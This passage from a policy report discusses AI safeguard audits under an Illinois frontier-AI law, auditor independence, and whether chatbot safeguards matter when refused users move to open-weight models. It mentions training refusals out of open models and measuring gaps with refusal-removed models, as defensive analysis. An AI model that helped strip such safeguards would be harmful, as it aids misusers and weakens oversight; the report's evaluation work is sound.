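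The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, but may ban note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any significant departures and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A bad report may harm a developer more than these penalties, which are small for companies of this size.

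*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) notes that these audits check whether companies meet their own standards. A company with a vague plan may therefore pass easily.

The Illinois law is also about disasters. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, and only if a model contributes in certain ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. Neither the bank messages nor a harmful conversation with a user who has mania would qualify. An audit under this law would therefore not show whether the safeguards are adequate for most of the uses that an ordinary customer might worry about.

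### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The law forbids either side from having a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient, and a developer that dislikes one report can hire someone else for the next.

Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. They also recommend disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They want a non-profit body, modelled on the PCAOB, to oversee auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, and they call for urgent work on other ways of paying for audits.

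Developers could pay into a common fund, from which a regulator would hire an auditor for each company for a fixed term of, say, three years. This would remove most of the auditor's incentive to please the company. But the regulator would have to choose well, which may be hard while so few organisations have the necessary skills. Until something like this exists, an audit report should at least disclose how much the developer paid, how long the auditor has held the job and whether the developer approached anyone else first.

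### Blocked users who go elsewhere

Someone refused by one chatbot can try another, and Cisco's success rates varied so widely between models that the next one may be a much easier target. People can also run open-weight models without the provider's filters or monitoring, and can often train the refusals away. Some people conclude that safeguards on commercial chatbots are pointless because they annoy honest users while criminals use something else.

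The strength of this argument depends on how many people switch and how good the alternative is. In the simplified calculation, safeguards block or deter 920 of the 1,000 would-be misusers and prevent 46 attacks a year. The table shows how many attacks the safeguards would prevent if some of those 920 people used an open model instead.

| Increase in success from the open model | Nobody switches | Half switch | Everyone switches |
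|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 46 | 41 | 37 |
| 3 points | 46 | 32 | 18 |
| 5 points, the same as the chatbot | 46 | 23 | 0 |

Safeguards are pointless only in the bottom right corner, where the open model is just as useful and everyone switches to it. How much they matter in practice depends on how close real conditions are to that corner.

Open models are probably almost as good as commercial ones for scam texts, since writing a convincing message doesn't take the best model available. Even so, some petty fraudsters won't bother to switch. The gap between the best commercial models and the best open ones matters more for the most dangerous tasks. General benchmarks don't measure that gap well, because an open model could be far behind in mathematics but good enough for a particular attack. In Anthropic's tests during the Fable 5 dispute, the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the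 same software flaws, so there was no useful gap in finding them.

An auditor can measure the gap between the commercial model and the strongest open model by giving the same tasks to two groups of comparable novices. One group uses the commercial model without safeguards, and the other uses the open model with its refusals removed. If the second group does just as well, the commercial model's safeguards add little protection. The auditor should repeat the trial whenever a much stronger open model appears.

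Even a temporary gap has some value. If open models reach the same ability nine months later, safeguards that prevent 46 attacks a year will have prevented about 35 by then. Defenders can also use the time to fix the weaknesses that attackers would exploit, and the delay is worth much less if they don't. The AI Security Institute gives hardening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks as an example.

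Running a large open model also takes expensive hardware and some technical knowledge, which would stop some novices. It would probably stop fewer than these requirements suggest, because other companies sell online access to open models they host.

A commercial provider also keeps records that it can use to investigate a user or alert the police, while nobody monitors a model on a private computer. But this can also count against safeguards, because those that drive dangerous people to private models remove them from the provider's view.

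Another problem with excusing weak safeguards by pointing to the alternatives is that the alternatives may have weak safeguards too. The example safety case compares the risk with a world in which the developer never released its chatbot, and that world may include other companies' models. If two equally capable chatbots have no safeguards, each provider can truthfully argue that its own adds almost no risk, because misusers could use the other. Together, the two might still cause 50 extra attacks a year. The Illinois law partly closes this loophole. It excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in much the same form, but only if people can get that information from a source other than another such AI model.

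The argument is also weak for users who mean no harm. Someone with mania who asks a chatbot about a risky plan isn't necessarily looking for the most permissive model, and may well keep talking if the reply is careful. A better reply can prevent harm in that conversation, whatever other models would have written.
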